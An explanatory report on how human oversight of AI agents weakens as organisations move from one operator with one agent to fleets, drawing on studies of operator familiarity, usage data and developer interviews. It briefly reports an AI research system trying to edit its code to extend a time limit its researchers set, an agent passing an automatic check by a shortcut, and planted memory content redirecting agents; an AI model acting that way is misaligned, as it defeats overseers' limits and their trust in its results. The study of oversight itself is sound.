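# What human oversight loses when one person with one AI agent becomes an organisation with a fleet of agents

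## One person with one agent, and an organisation with thousands

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as files, email, code or payments. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent told to pay this month's bills can open a mailbox, read the attachments, look up each supplier and send the money. Some of those steps are hard to undo, so the companies that sell agents commonly promise human oversight, meaning that a person will notice when something goes wrong and correct it.

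How much one person can do to oversee agents depends on how many there are. Someone who directs one agent every day learns what it usually does and where it tends to fail. An organisation with thousands of agents cannot give each one an overseer like that, so it relies on samples, automated monitors and records. Whether these make up for the lost personal knowledge is partly a question about AI and partly a question about organisations that medicine, banking and auditing faced long before AI.

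### How an agent works

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a large language model joined to an "action layer". The model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more, interprets the person's goal and plans the steps to reach it. The action layer carries out the plan using tools, memory and outside services. When a step fails or a file is missing, the model revises the plan and continues.

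People have always handed actions over to machines, but with an agent they also hand over discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. Passi and Singh say that failures typically arise in the gap between what a person asked for and what the agent did. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. In testing, some of its experiments ran past the time limit the researchers had set. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

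A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, from instruction to stop. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the best public description of an ordinary session. It analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A typical session has about four turns. In each, the person writes a prompt, and the agent then takes around ten actions and produces about 2,400 words. That comes to roughly 40 actions and close to 10,000 words per session, or about 40 minutes of reading at an ordinary pace. On average, the person makes about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. These figures exclude sessions that run without anybody typing, which make up a substantial share of use.

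A language model does not by itself retain anything from one session to the next. The surrounding software provides continuity by adding text to the model's input when a session begins. Some of this text is standing instructions, which are rules and preferences that somebody wrote down, such as "never pay a new supplier without asking me". The rest includes memory, which consists of notes that the agent or its software saved from earlier sessions. If the person mentioned a preference in March and it was never written down, the agent will not have it in April, though the person may well remember it.

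Sessions also leave a log. A full log records the instruction, each use of a tool with its time and result, the files or accounts that changed, and the agent's permissions. An audit log is a log that an organisation keeps for later review. The log includes the intentions of the operator, the person directing the agent, only if the operator typed them.

### What oversight consists of

Passi and Singh define oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and address the agents' failures. They divide it into four components. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail. Observation is seeing enough of what the system does. Control is a real ability to shape its behaviour, for instance through permissions and constraints. Intervention is stepping in while a failure can still be contained.

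The order matters to their argument. Product designers and regulators tend to focus on intervention, so users get pause buttons, approval prompts and undo options. But a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Without the first three components, Passi and Singh argue, the person in the loop becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures caused by other people's choices.

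They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists run agents on repeatable research tasks and then inspect the outputs and logs. This setting is favourable for oversight because the scientists are experts in the task and their purpose is to examine the work closely. Most organisations that deploy agents want to spend less time checking the work.

### Two arrangements

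In the first arrangement, one person has one assistant with access to that person's own mail, files or payments. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are current products of this kind. Passi and Singh describe an earlier one, the "agent mode" that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in 2025. It navigates websites through a browser, logs into accounts when the user authorises it and, according to OpenAI, asks permission before doing anything consequential. The person who gives the instructions also sees the results and bears the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing. That person holds all four components of oversight, but may exercise them badly.

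The second arrangement is a fleet of many agents run by one organisation. They are often copies of the same model with different tasks, permissions and memories. A timetable or another agent may start a session without a person's prompt. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports agents that pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. Passi and Singh point out that failures can then arise between agents, as when one hands incomplete information to the next. A weakness in the shared model can also appear in every copy at once. The copies still become different from one another as each collects its own notes and instructions, so someone who knows one well knows the others only in part.

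From here on, this report uses an invented example with round numbers. A bookkeeper at a small firm has one agent that handles invoices. In each session, the agent takes an invoice from the mailbox, reads the supplier, amount and bank details, compares them with the order, enters the bill in the ledger and prepares the payment. It runs 100 sessions a week. A large company has 1,000 such agents across its branches and subsidiaries, and together they run 100,000 sessions a week.

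Suppose a quick look at a finished session takes two minutes, which is a guess. The bookkeeper can look at all 100 sessions in three hours and twenty minutes, which is tedious but possible. The company would need about 3,330 hours a week, or 83 people working full time. How it assigns the sessions also matters. If each session goes to whichever reviewer is free, a reviewer reads 1,200 a week and sees any particular agent about once. If each reviewer keeps the same 12 agents, they see each agent 100 times a week, as the bookkeeper does, but can give it only a twelfth of the attention. How many agents one person can really supervise is an empirical question. Under either arrangement, a company that bought agents to save labour is unlikely to hire 83 reviewers.

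### How wide the gap has become at one company

The most detailed figures on a real fleet come from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study found that by August 2026 interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. It draws on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, a staff survey, calendars, internal messages, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

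The six-to-one ratio depends on how agent and human hours are counted. According to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary, agent hours cover only sessions that employees started themselves, plus the hours of any sub-agents. They include the time the model spends computing and using tools, but exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. Human hours are headcount times 40 a week. Leaving out agents that run without an employee lowers the ratio. Other choices may raise it, since people at a fast-growing AI company often work more than 40 hours a week, and part of the agents' time is idle if shorter waits count. In the research organisation alone, the ratio was 19 to one.

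Press accounts disagree about when agents first overtook people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives March 2026, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which follows the Guardian, gives May. The two dates most likely refer to different measures. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, the March date is based on a count that includes both autonomous agents and those that employees direct.

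Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists how well people oversee the actions of AI agents as one of three things frontier labs should report publicly. It also announces a plan to let outside evaluators check the numbers from inside the company. A rough calculation gives the number of agents running at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Anthropic's staff at more than 3,500. At 40 hours each, they work about 140,000 hours a week. Six agent hours for each of those makes 840,000, the equivalent of 5,000 agents running day and night. The estimate is crude because it counts sub-agents, leaves out the autonomous agents and relies on an uncertain ratio.

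The agents spend much of their time waiting. About 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions went by while the agent waited for a person's input, which is why Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. They also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write, assuming 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

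| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who read day and night would still fall far behind. The figure for finance and accounting may be more relevant, because an invoice agent would belong to that department. That figure already exceeds a full working week, even though nobody in the department writes software for a living.

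Reading time is only a rough measure of the work oversight takes. Much of what an agent writes is intermediate output that a sensible overseer wouldn't read in full. But 250 words a minute is a pace for reading ordinary prose, and checking a contract or a piece of code against its purpose is slower. Adjusting for both is unlikely to bring 424 hours down to something a person could manage.

Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as writing guides for agents, planning and reviewing agents' tasks, building dashboards, and monitoring chains of agents. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' chats with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to 박정환, an automated classifier identified meta-work in a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so the measurement doesn't support Bot Mutiny's report that it takes up 22% of employees' time. The share was highest in infrastructure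 teams, at 29%. Hochstein's examples from the study include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and an agent set to review another's output. The number of guides that employees had written for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500, according to Zhou (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*. With that many guides, someone has to maintain them.

None of this had visibly damaged the work. The researchers compared agent-written and human-written code from the same employee, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often colleagues later deleted or reversed it. This is only partly reassuring, because deletions and reversals reflect only the faults somebody has found, and people in a company short of attention may find fewer. The result also may not apply to work such as paying invoices, which lacks the automatic tests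 that software has.

### How far other companies resemble it

Anthropic makes the agents it was studying, and it had tripled in size within a year. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues present the company as a possible leading indicator for the economy. It may be one, but it has published no raw data that outsiders could use to check the results. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of a report that came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. It is safest to read the study as showing how wide the gap can become when a company adopts agents with hardly any restraint.

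For a second study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the same researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, lists AI start-ups, century-old firms, manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers, all American enterprise customers speaking anonymously. The researchers picked the companies for variety and don't claim that they represent the economy. Neely (2026) remarks in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that a vendor interviewing its own customers produces a signal rather than a census. The sample presumably includes few firms that tried agents and gave up.

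So the interviews cannot establish how common fleets are, but they do show that companies far from Anthropic's line of business are changing who does the checking. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and they said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles around it. Neely reports that one company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of human reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query the company's databases themselves with AI. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. If so, the second company will later have fewer people who can recognise a wrong answer.

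## What an operator knows about an agent after months of work

Someone who directs one agent for months learns how that agent behaves in that job. This knowledge, called familiarity here, is distinct from what the person knows about AI in general or about the task. It is narrower than the skill of questioning a database, which junior analysts learn by writing and defending their own queries.

Suppose the bookkeeper moves to another firm, whose invoice agent runs on the same model. General knowledge, such as double-entry bookkeeping or how to give clear instructions, is useful there on the first morning, while familiarity has to be learned again. Some of what they relearn is more about the firm than the software, and it counts as familiarity to the extent that it helps someone judge the agent's work.

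Goodman and Leyden (1991), in *Familiarity and Group Productivity*, studied 26 crews in two underground coal mines. They defined familiarity as a worker's specific knowledge of the machinery, physical conditions, people and ways of working in one workplace. The sections of a mine often had the same general type of machine, but individual machines differed in manufacturer, age and maintenance. Similarly, agents that share a model differ in their notes, instructions and permissions.

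Goodman and Leyden counted how often in the previous three weeks each miner had worked in the same job, section and crew as on a given day. Crews with lower familiarity mined less coal. But the count measures only exposure, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not easily tell how fast miners learned or forgot. Time spent working with an agent also measures only exposure. After six months, a bookkeeper who approved every payment without reading it would still have very little familiarity with the agent.

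### The parts of familiarity

Familiarity with an agent has five parts, which differ in how easily they pass to somebody else.

Over months of work, an operator learns the agent's baseline, which is what it normally does. After six months and about 2,600 sessions, the bookkeeper knows that the agent sets aside three or four invoices a week because an order number is missing. A week with none would look odd, even if each session looked fine on its own. The cause may be harmless, such as a supplier correcting its forms, so a departure from the baseline is only a reason to check. The baseline can also include mistakes. If the agent has charged delivery costs to the wrong account since its first day, that looks normal, and nothing prompts the bookkeeper to question it.

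An operator remembers the circumstances of an agent's past errors as well as the errors themselves. Suppose the agent once paid a credit note as if it were an invoice, after a supplier had put both in one file. The bookkeeper now checks every combined file carefully and skims the rest. Checking five files a week carefully takes less time than checking a hundred, and those five are the kind the agent has got wrong before. Skimming would miss a new kind of error, though. Many of the old errors were never logged, because the bookkeeper fixed them in a few seconds.

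The operator also wants things they never wrote down. The bookkeeper likes to pay one small local supplier early, because its owner is often short of cash. An agent that pays on the due date breaks no instruction, and only the bookkeeper can see that it did the wrong thing. In a case from Passi and Singh's fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's norm is to average the measurements for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

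Operators could write everything down, but the same team argued about how much detail to include. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it use more tokens and so cost more to run. Detailed instructions also take the operator's time, because someone who spells out every step of a method has already done much of the work they meant to delegate.

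The operator also knows what they have told the agent, and can compare it with what the agent still has. In March the bookkeeper phoned a supplier to confirm its new bank account, then told the agent. The software may never have saved that note, or by June may have shortened it or left it out of the agent's input. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that an agent's beliefs may sit in explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters, which makes them harder to correct. He also warns that hostile content can enter an agent's memory and redirect its behaviour long afterwards. A bookkeeper who finds a note about new bank details and knows they never gave it has a reason to stop the payment, while anyone without that history would see an ordinary note.

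Finally, the operator learns of some outcomes without checking, because they bear the consequences. If the agent misses a payment, the supplier phones the bookkeeper, not a reviewer in another building. If it pays twice, the supplier may keep the money and say nothing. Over time the bookkeeper learns which failures they will hear about anyway, and can save their checking for the rest.

### What familiarity is not

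Domain expertise is knowledge of the work itself. An experienced accountant can spot a wrong tax rate on any invoice, whoever or whatever processed it, but may not know that a particular agent has trouble with combined files. Harvard Business Review's *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2013) gives some evidence that these two kinds of knowledge are separate. It reports research that measured how often members of project teams at Wipro, an Indian technology company, had worked together over the previous three years. When familiarity rose by 50%, defects fell by 19% and deviations from budget by 30%. Familiarity also predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or project managers did. These teams were made up of people, who adapt to each other, so part of the benefit may not come from one person's knowledge of another. With an agent, the person has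 to do most of the lasting adapting.

General skill with AI tools, such as knowing that language models can misread scanned tables or may guess when an instruction is vague, also carries over to other agents. Passi and Singh list AI literacy, domain expertise and familiarity with the task as separate factors that affect what a user needs to see. Familiarity with the agent is a further factor, because someone could have all three of theirs and still be new to this agent.

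Familiarity is knowledge of an agent, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. Goodman and Leyden similarly separate familiarity from friendship and from how workers feel about one another. Knowing an agent well can lower an operator's trust in it, at least for combined files. Trust can also grow without knowledge. Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable agents make users complacent, so a long run of good work may leave an operator more confident and less observant. Whether familiar operators catch more errors is still an open question, which the definition of familiarity doesn't settle.

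Situation awareness means knowing what is happening now. Foster observes that a person who makes a request and sees the response keeps an accurate picture of what the system is doing, whereas an agent that runs continuously acts between the person's checks. A bookkeeper back from two weeks' leave has familiarity but hardly any situation awareness, while the reverse is true of a temporary worker who has watched the screen all morning. An observer needs both to notice a departure from the baseline, because they have to compare what is happening now with what usually happens.

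### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Much of what the bookkeeper knows could be written down, but nobody has taken the time. The preference for paying a local supplier early, for example, would fit in one sentence. Other parts are hard to put into writing, for a reason described by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to explain how, and may even be wrong about how they do it. Polanyi argues that people know some things by attending to them and others by relying on them while attending to something else. A person who recognises a friend attends to the whole face and relies on details of the eyes, mouth and chin that they cannot list. Any description they gave would fit millions of other people. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated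 when investigators showed him pictures of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about.

An operator's sense of what is normal for an agent is likely to be partly tacit, meaning that they cannot name everything they rely on. A bookkeeper, for example, may feel that something is off in a list of payments before they can say what is unusual about it.

Asking operators to explain why something feels wrong can produce a wrong rule. Polanyi cites experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People came to expect the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Similarly, a bookkeeper might blame an odd-looking amount when they had noticed the order of the payments. A monitor that followed the bookkeeper's written explanation would then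 check the amounts instead of the order.

Polanyi holds that such knowledge can be partly spelled out. Analysts can film a skilled worker and identify some of the movements that make up the skill, which helps in training. But learners still have to discover for themselves how to combine the movements. Similarly, medical students cannot use the symptoms they learn from a textbook until they have practised at the bedside. By analogy, a written guide to an agent would shorten a new operator's apprenticeship but not replace it.

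The comparison with recognising a face is limited, because an agent's work consists largely of text, numbers and times that software can store, while a face comes with no such record. A program could detect an unusual order of payments even if the bookkeeper never managed to describe it. So the difficulty of putting tacit knowledge into words limits what operators can report more than it limits what software can measure about agents.

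### Knowledge that other people cannot check

An operator may also know things they can state but have no way of showing to be true. Economists call such knowledge soft information. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, contrast it with hard information, such as a company's sales figure, which people can record as numbers and send to a stranger without losing its meaning. A lender's judgement that a company's owner is honest is soft, because it depends on who made it and under what circumstances.

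Scoring a judgement makes it hard information only if the scores are comparable. If two branches score their agents' reliability from one to five, a three must mean the same in both. Liberti and Petersen add that people often collect soft information before they know what it will be useful for, so they struggle to decide what to write down. A bookkeeper who hears in passing that a supplier is moving premises has no reason to record it until an email arrives with new bank details.

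In *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, Stein (2002) explains why the difference matters to large organisations. Stein took the notion from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about knowledge that only people on the spot possess, and extended it to people's reasons for acquiring such knowledge.

1. A loan officer in Little Rock gets to know the head of a small company and comes to believe that this person is honest, prudent and hardworking. No report can prove it to the officer's superiors.
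2. Getting to know borrowers takes effort, and the effort pays off only if the officer can act on what they learn.
3. In a small bank the officer also controls the money. They can count on having funds to lend, so the effort is worthwhile.
4. In a large bank, somebody higher up may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut Little Rock's funds. The officer's knowledge then goes to waste, since they can neither use it nor pass it on convincingly.
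5. Officers in the large bank foresee this and put less effort into knowing their borrowers.
6. With hard information the effect reverses. An officer who can prove that local prospects are good may win more funds, and so has a stronger reason to investigate than the head of a small bank does.

Stein's working paper of 2000, an earlier version of the article, turns this into a small model. A firm has two divisions with two projects each, and every project is good or bad with equal probability. Let g(1) and g(2) be the net return on a good project that receives one or two units of capital, and b(1) the return on a bad project that receives one. A manager who has two units and no information gives one to each project. A manager who knows that one project is good and the other bad puts both units into the good one. That situation arises half the time, so the value of being informed is

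D = ½ × [g(2) − g(1) − b(1)].

With Stein's illustrative values of 0.19, 0.10 and 0.05, the value of being informed, D, is 0.02. This value falls if a chief executive has a probability q of finding out whether either division has two good projects, and gives all the capital to one division if only that division has them. A manager with one good and one bad project then loses all their capital if the chief executive finds out that the other division has two good ones. The other division has two good ones a quarter of the time, so the value of being informed falls to (1 − q/4) × D, or 0.015 if the chief executive always finds out. With hard information the value rises instead, because proof of good projects brings in extra capital. The extra reward can be around ten times D.

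Such a large reward for proof has side effects. If managers can choose between learning something useful and documenting something provable, they document too much, and the firm fills with thorough reports that contain little information. Managers also stay silent when both their projects are bad, and the chief executive cannot tell them from managers who found nothing out.

Stein accepts that a hierarchy may outperform small firms when the gain from moving money to where it earns most outweighs the loss of local knowledge. Economists have since tested the theory on banks, and their results are more directly relevant to organisations that lose personal knowledge as they grow.

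For agents, authority over permissions takes the place of authority over capital. The bookkeeper who senses trouble can stop the agent paying new suppliers that afternoon, so they have a reason to study it. In the large company, head office may set the permissions of all 1,000 agents. A branch employee who reports that an agent "seems off" gives head office nothing to check, and after a few such reports the employee may stop paying attention to the agent. This is a prediction from an analogy. Stein's managers want bigger budgets, whereas a branch employee who has to answer the supplier's phone calls has a reason to study the agent whatever head office does. The prediction that large firms produce too many written reports may carry over more easily, since any branch that wants an exception for its agent will have to document its case.

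### Three hard cases

An operator's knowledge of an agent can go out of date when the agent changes, and the organisation can lose that knowledge when the operator leaves. An organisation can replace the model, erase the memory or change the person in charge without changing the other two. Foster asks whether an agent remains the same one after such changes, but leaves the question open. Oversight doesn't require an answer, because it depends on which parts of the operator's knowledge are still true and whether the person in charge has them.

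| Part of familiarity | New model overnight | Memory erased, same model | New operator with full written history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unreliable until the operator observes it afresh | Survives where the habit came from the model | Partly recoverable from the records |
| Past errors and their circumstances | True of the past, possibly misleading now | Survives where the error came from the model | Survives where somebody recorded them |
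| Unwritten wants | Survives | Survives | Lost, apart from traces in corrections |
| What the operator told the agent | Survives, though the new model may act on it differently | Survives only in the operator's head and records | Survives where the history includes it |
| Consequences the operator would notice | Survives, though new kinds of failure may stay out of sight | Survives | Depends on whether the new operator bears them |

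When a new model replaces an old one, the operator's knowledge of what to check suffers most. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in systems that only gave recommendations, before language-model agents existed. It describes a hypothetical doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

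The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose the old model gets five of the week's 100 invoices wrong, all of them in foreign currencies. The bookkeeper checks every foreign invoice and catches all five. The new model gets only two wrong, but both are domestic invoices. The bookkeeper still checks only the foreign ones, so wrong payments rise from none to two.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the invoice example, the score is 93 out of 95, or about 98%. A high score is therefore no protection if the few new errors are in cases nobody checks.

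In one experiment, paid online workers played a game with an AI system called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead use a method that was always right, but this earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's label would also have earned nothing on average, so workers could gain only by learning when it failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they earned less than they would have without the update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

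Ordinary training does not ensure that an update will be harmless. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, the first of each pair on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second was always better overall, but its compatibility score, the share of the first model's correct predictions that it also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training reduced the problem. Up to a point this reduced accuracy only slightly, but beyond that the developer had to choose between accuracy and compatibility.

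A follow-up paper, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020), adjusted the penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users. The spread suggests that an update can suit one person's expectations far better than another's, which is awkward when a model serves thousands of operators who have each learned to check different things.

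Marvin's errors followed a fixed rule about visible features, and workers saw the result of every decision at once. A language-model agent's errors are seldom so regular, so its operator probably has a less exact understanding of them to lose when the model changes. But the operator may not hear about a wrong payment for weeks, which makes the new model's errors slower to learn. It would help if the operator at least knew that the model had changed, because they could then check more widely for a while, as they did when the agent was new.

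Erasing the memory leaves the operator with knowledge that the agent no longer has. If the agent had trouble with combined files because of the model, the trouble will continue, and the bookkeeper's habit of opening them stays useful. If only a saved note kept the agent from paying a certain supplier twice, the old error may return. The bookkeeper often won't know which habits came from the model and which from the memory until they see what the agent does next. They can repeat their instructions, but will probably remember some only when the agent gets something wrong. A fresh start does have the advantage of removing obsolete exceptions and any notes that an outsider planted.

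A new operator can learn a lot from a full written history. Reading six months of sessions at two minutes each would take about 87 hours, more than two working weeks, though a program could count the usual number of exceptions in moments. The operator could also see that the previous bookkeeper had paid one supplier early eleven times, but not why. If the reason was that the supplier's owner was short of cash, a successor who guesses that it was a discount for early payment may stop when the discount ends, or may carry on for years after the owner's cash problems are over.

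The successor, however, can still notice mistakes that the previous bookkeeper had stopped noticing. Delivery costs in the wrong account still look like a mistake to someone who has not yet learned what is normal for this agent.

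## Whether knowing the agent helps people catch its mistakes

The available evidence suggests that familiarity with an agent helps most before it starts work, when the operator decides what to delegate and what to forbid. Familiarity seems to offer little protection when the operator has to approve one action after another. The evidence comes from usage data, interviews, an experiment with approval prompts and accounts of individual failures. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve planting errors in an agent's work and comparing how many its regular operator and an equally skilled stranger each caught.

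### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. At the time, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could let it act without asking by switching to full auto-approval, and they could interrupt it at any point. The researchers compared people who had completed few sessions with people who had completed many, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025.

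People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Newcomers check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they can better predict when it will. The bookkeeper who skims most invoices but opens every combined file has made the same change.

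The same figures would fit people who had stopped paying attention. Someone tired of clicking "approve" might turn on auto-approval, do other work, and interrupt only when the agent takes too long. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the person already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. So at most about a third of interruptions clearly concerned a mistake, and some of those filled in facts that the person had left out. The breakdown combines all users, so it cannot show whether the extra interruptions by experienced users were corrections.

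Interruptions may have risen partly because a person who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while a person using auto-approval has to interrupt. But this would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and just 1% in the others (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9). That is a very wide gap, so experienced users probably also watch the agent differently or ask different things of it. Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. They are also an unusual group, because reaching 750 sessions within five months of signing up takes about five sessions a day, and people who disliked the agent will have left long before that.

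The Decoder read the result more coolly, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even they leave 91 turns in 100 alone.

Neither figure measures errors caught. Suppose two bookkeepers each run 100 sessions, 5 of which contain an error, and each interrupts 9. One stops four of the five errors, while the other stops none because all nine interruptions were about speed. Their interruption rates are the same, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to know how many errors there were, and usage data rarely include that.

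Anthropic's internal figures are also hard to interpret. From August to December 2025, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The employees were gaining experience, but new models also came out during those months, so employees may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

The agent also does some of this work itself by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help an inattentive operator as much as an attentive one. But the agent asks only when it registers some uncertainty, so its questions don't help people catch the mistakes it makes confidently.

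### Knowledge of the task

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions offers better evidence on outcomes, though it concerns domain expertise rather than familiarity with the agent. Claude read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spotting the month-end case it gets wrong.

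The study counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. It counted a session as troubled if there were clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
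| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up without any code, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

The troubled sessions are the most relevant to oversight, because in them the person had to correct the agent's mistakes. People who understood the task were better at this, and a background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

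The study did not compare knowing the task with knowing the agent, so it does not show which matters more. It compared sessions with the same kind of work, value, subject, month and broad occupational group, but it did not account for how long each person had used Claude Code. The sample has fewer than two sessions per person on average, so it contains little of anyone's history with the agent. People who seem expert may also be long-standing users who have learned how to phrase a request.

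The expertise rating is also partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a person may look more expert because the session went smoothly. The study also identifies trouble by its visible signs, so a session in which an agent paid the wrong supplier and nobody noticed would be counted as trouble-free.

The results give a reason to doubt that familiarity with an agent is enough without knowledge of the work. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, with only a little more between intermediate and expert. If that holds for invoices, a company's reviewers would need a working knowledge of bookkeeping, but not mastery. A company can hire people with that knowledge, but new hires won't already have six months' experience with its agents.

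### What experienced developers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), all Microsoft researchers, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee their agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Nearly all the developers used agents several times a week, and twelve worked at Microsoft.

The developers described four kinds of oversight work. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, for example by writing standing instructions or listing files it must never delete. They then planned the task with the agent, often breaking it into pieces small enough to test separately. They could monitor the agent while it worked, but most rarely did. They talked most about the fourth kind, reviewing the result afterwards.

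Familiarity with the agent appears most clearly in how developers set limits and planned. Developers based these limits on failures they had imagined or already seen. When planning, one relied on a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right. Developers gave short instructions where a standard solution existed and long ones where the agent would otherwise have to guess. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a different one hours later.

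Some developers also used a rough baseline while the agent worked, noticing when a run took abnormally long or a conversation went on for too many turns. One had found that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. This check takes little effort and catches certain failures, but it misses mistakes an agent makes in a run of normal length.

For the final review, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

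- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries and expected problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Passing a test shows only that the work meets the conditions the test checks. The agent that used a single fruit fly to represent a whole group also passed its automatic check. One developer who saw this problem argued that people could ignore the code altogether, but only if a human took full responsibility for the tests. Another developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit", but reading the code did not give him the knowledge to judge it.

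It is hard to say whether these shortcuts show good judgement or neglect. The researchers disagreed at first, one seeing risky shortcuts and the other ways of coping. After returning to the interviews, they settled on describing them as imperfect but necessary. A developer who has compared 50 plans with the resulting code has grounds for checking only the plan, while one who has never compared them is guessing. Both would describe their habit in much the same words, and nobody inspected the interviewed developers' code for missed errors.

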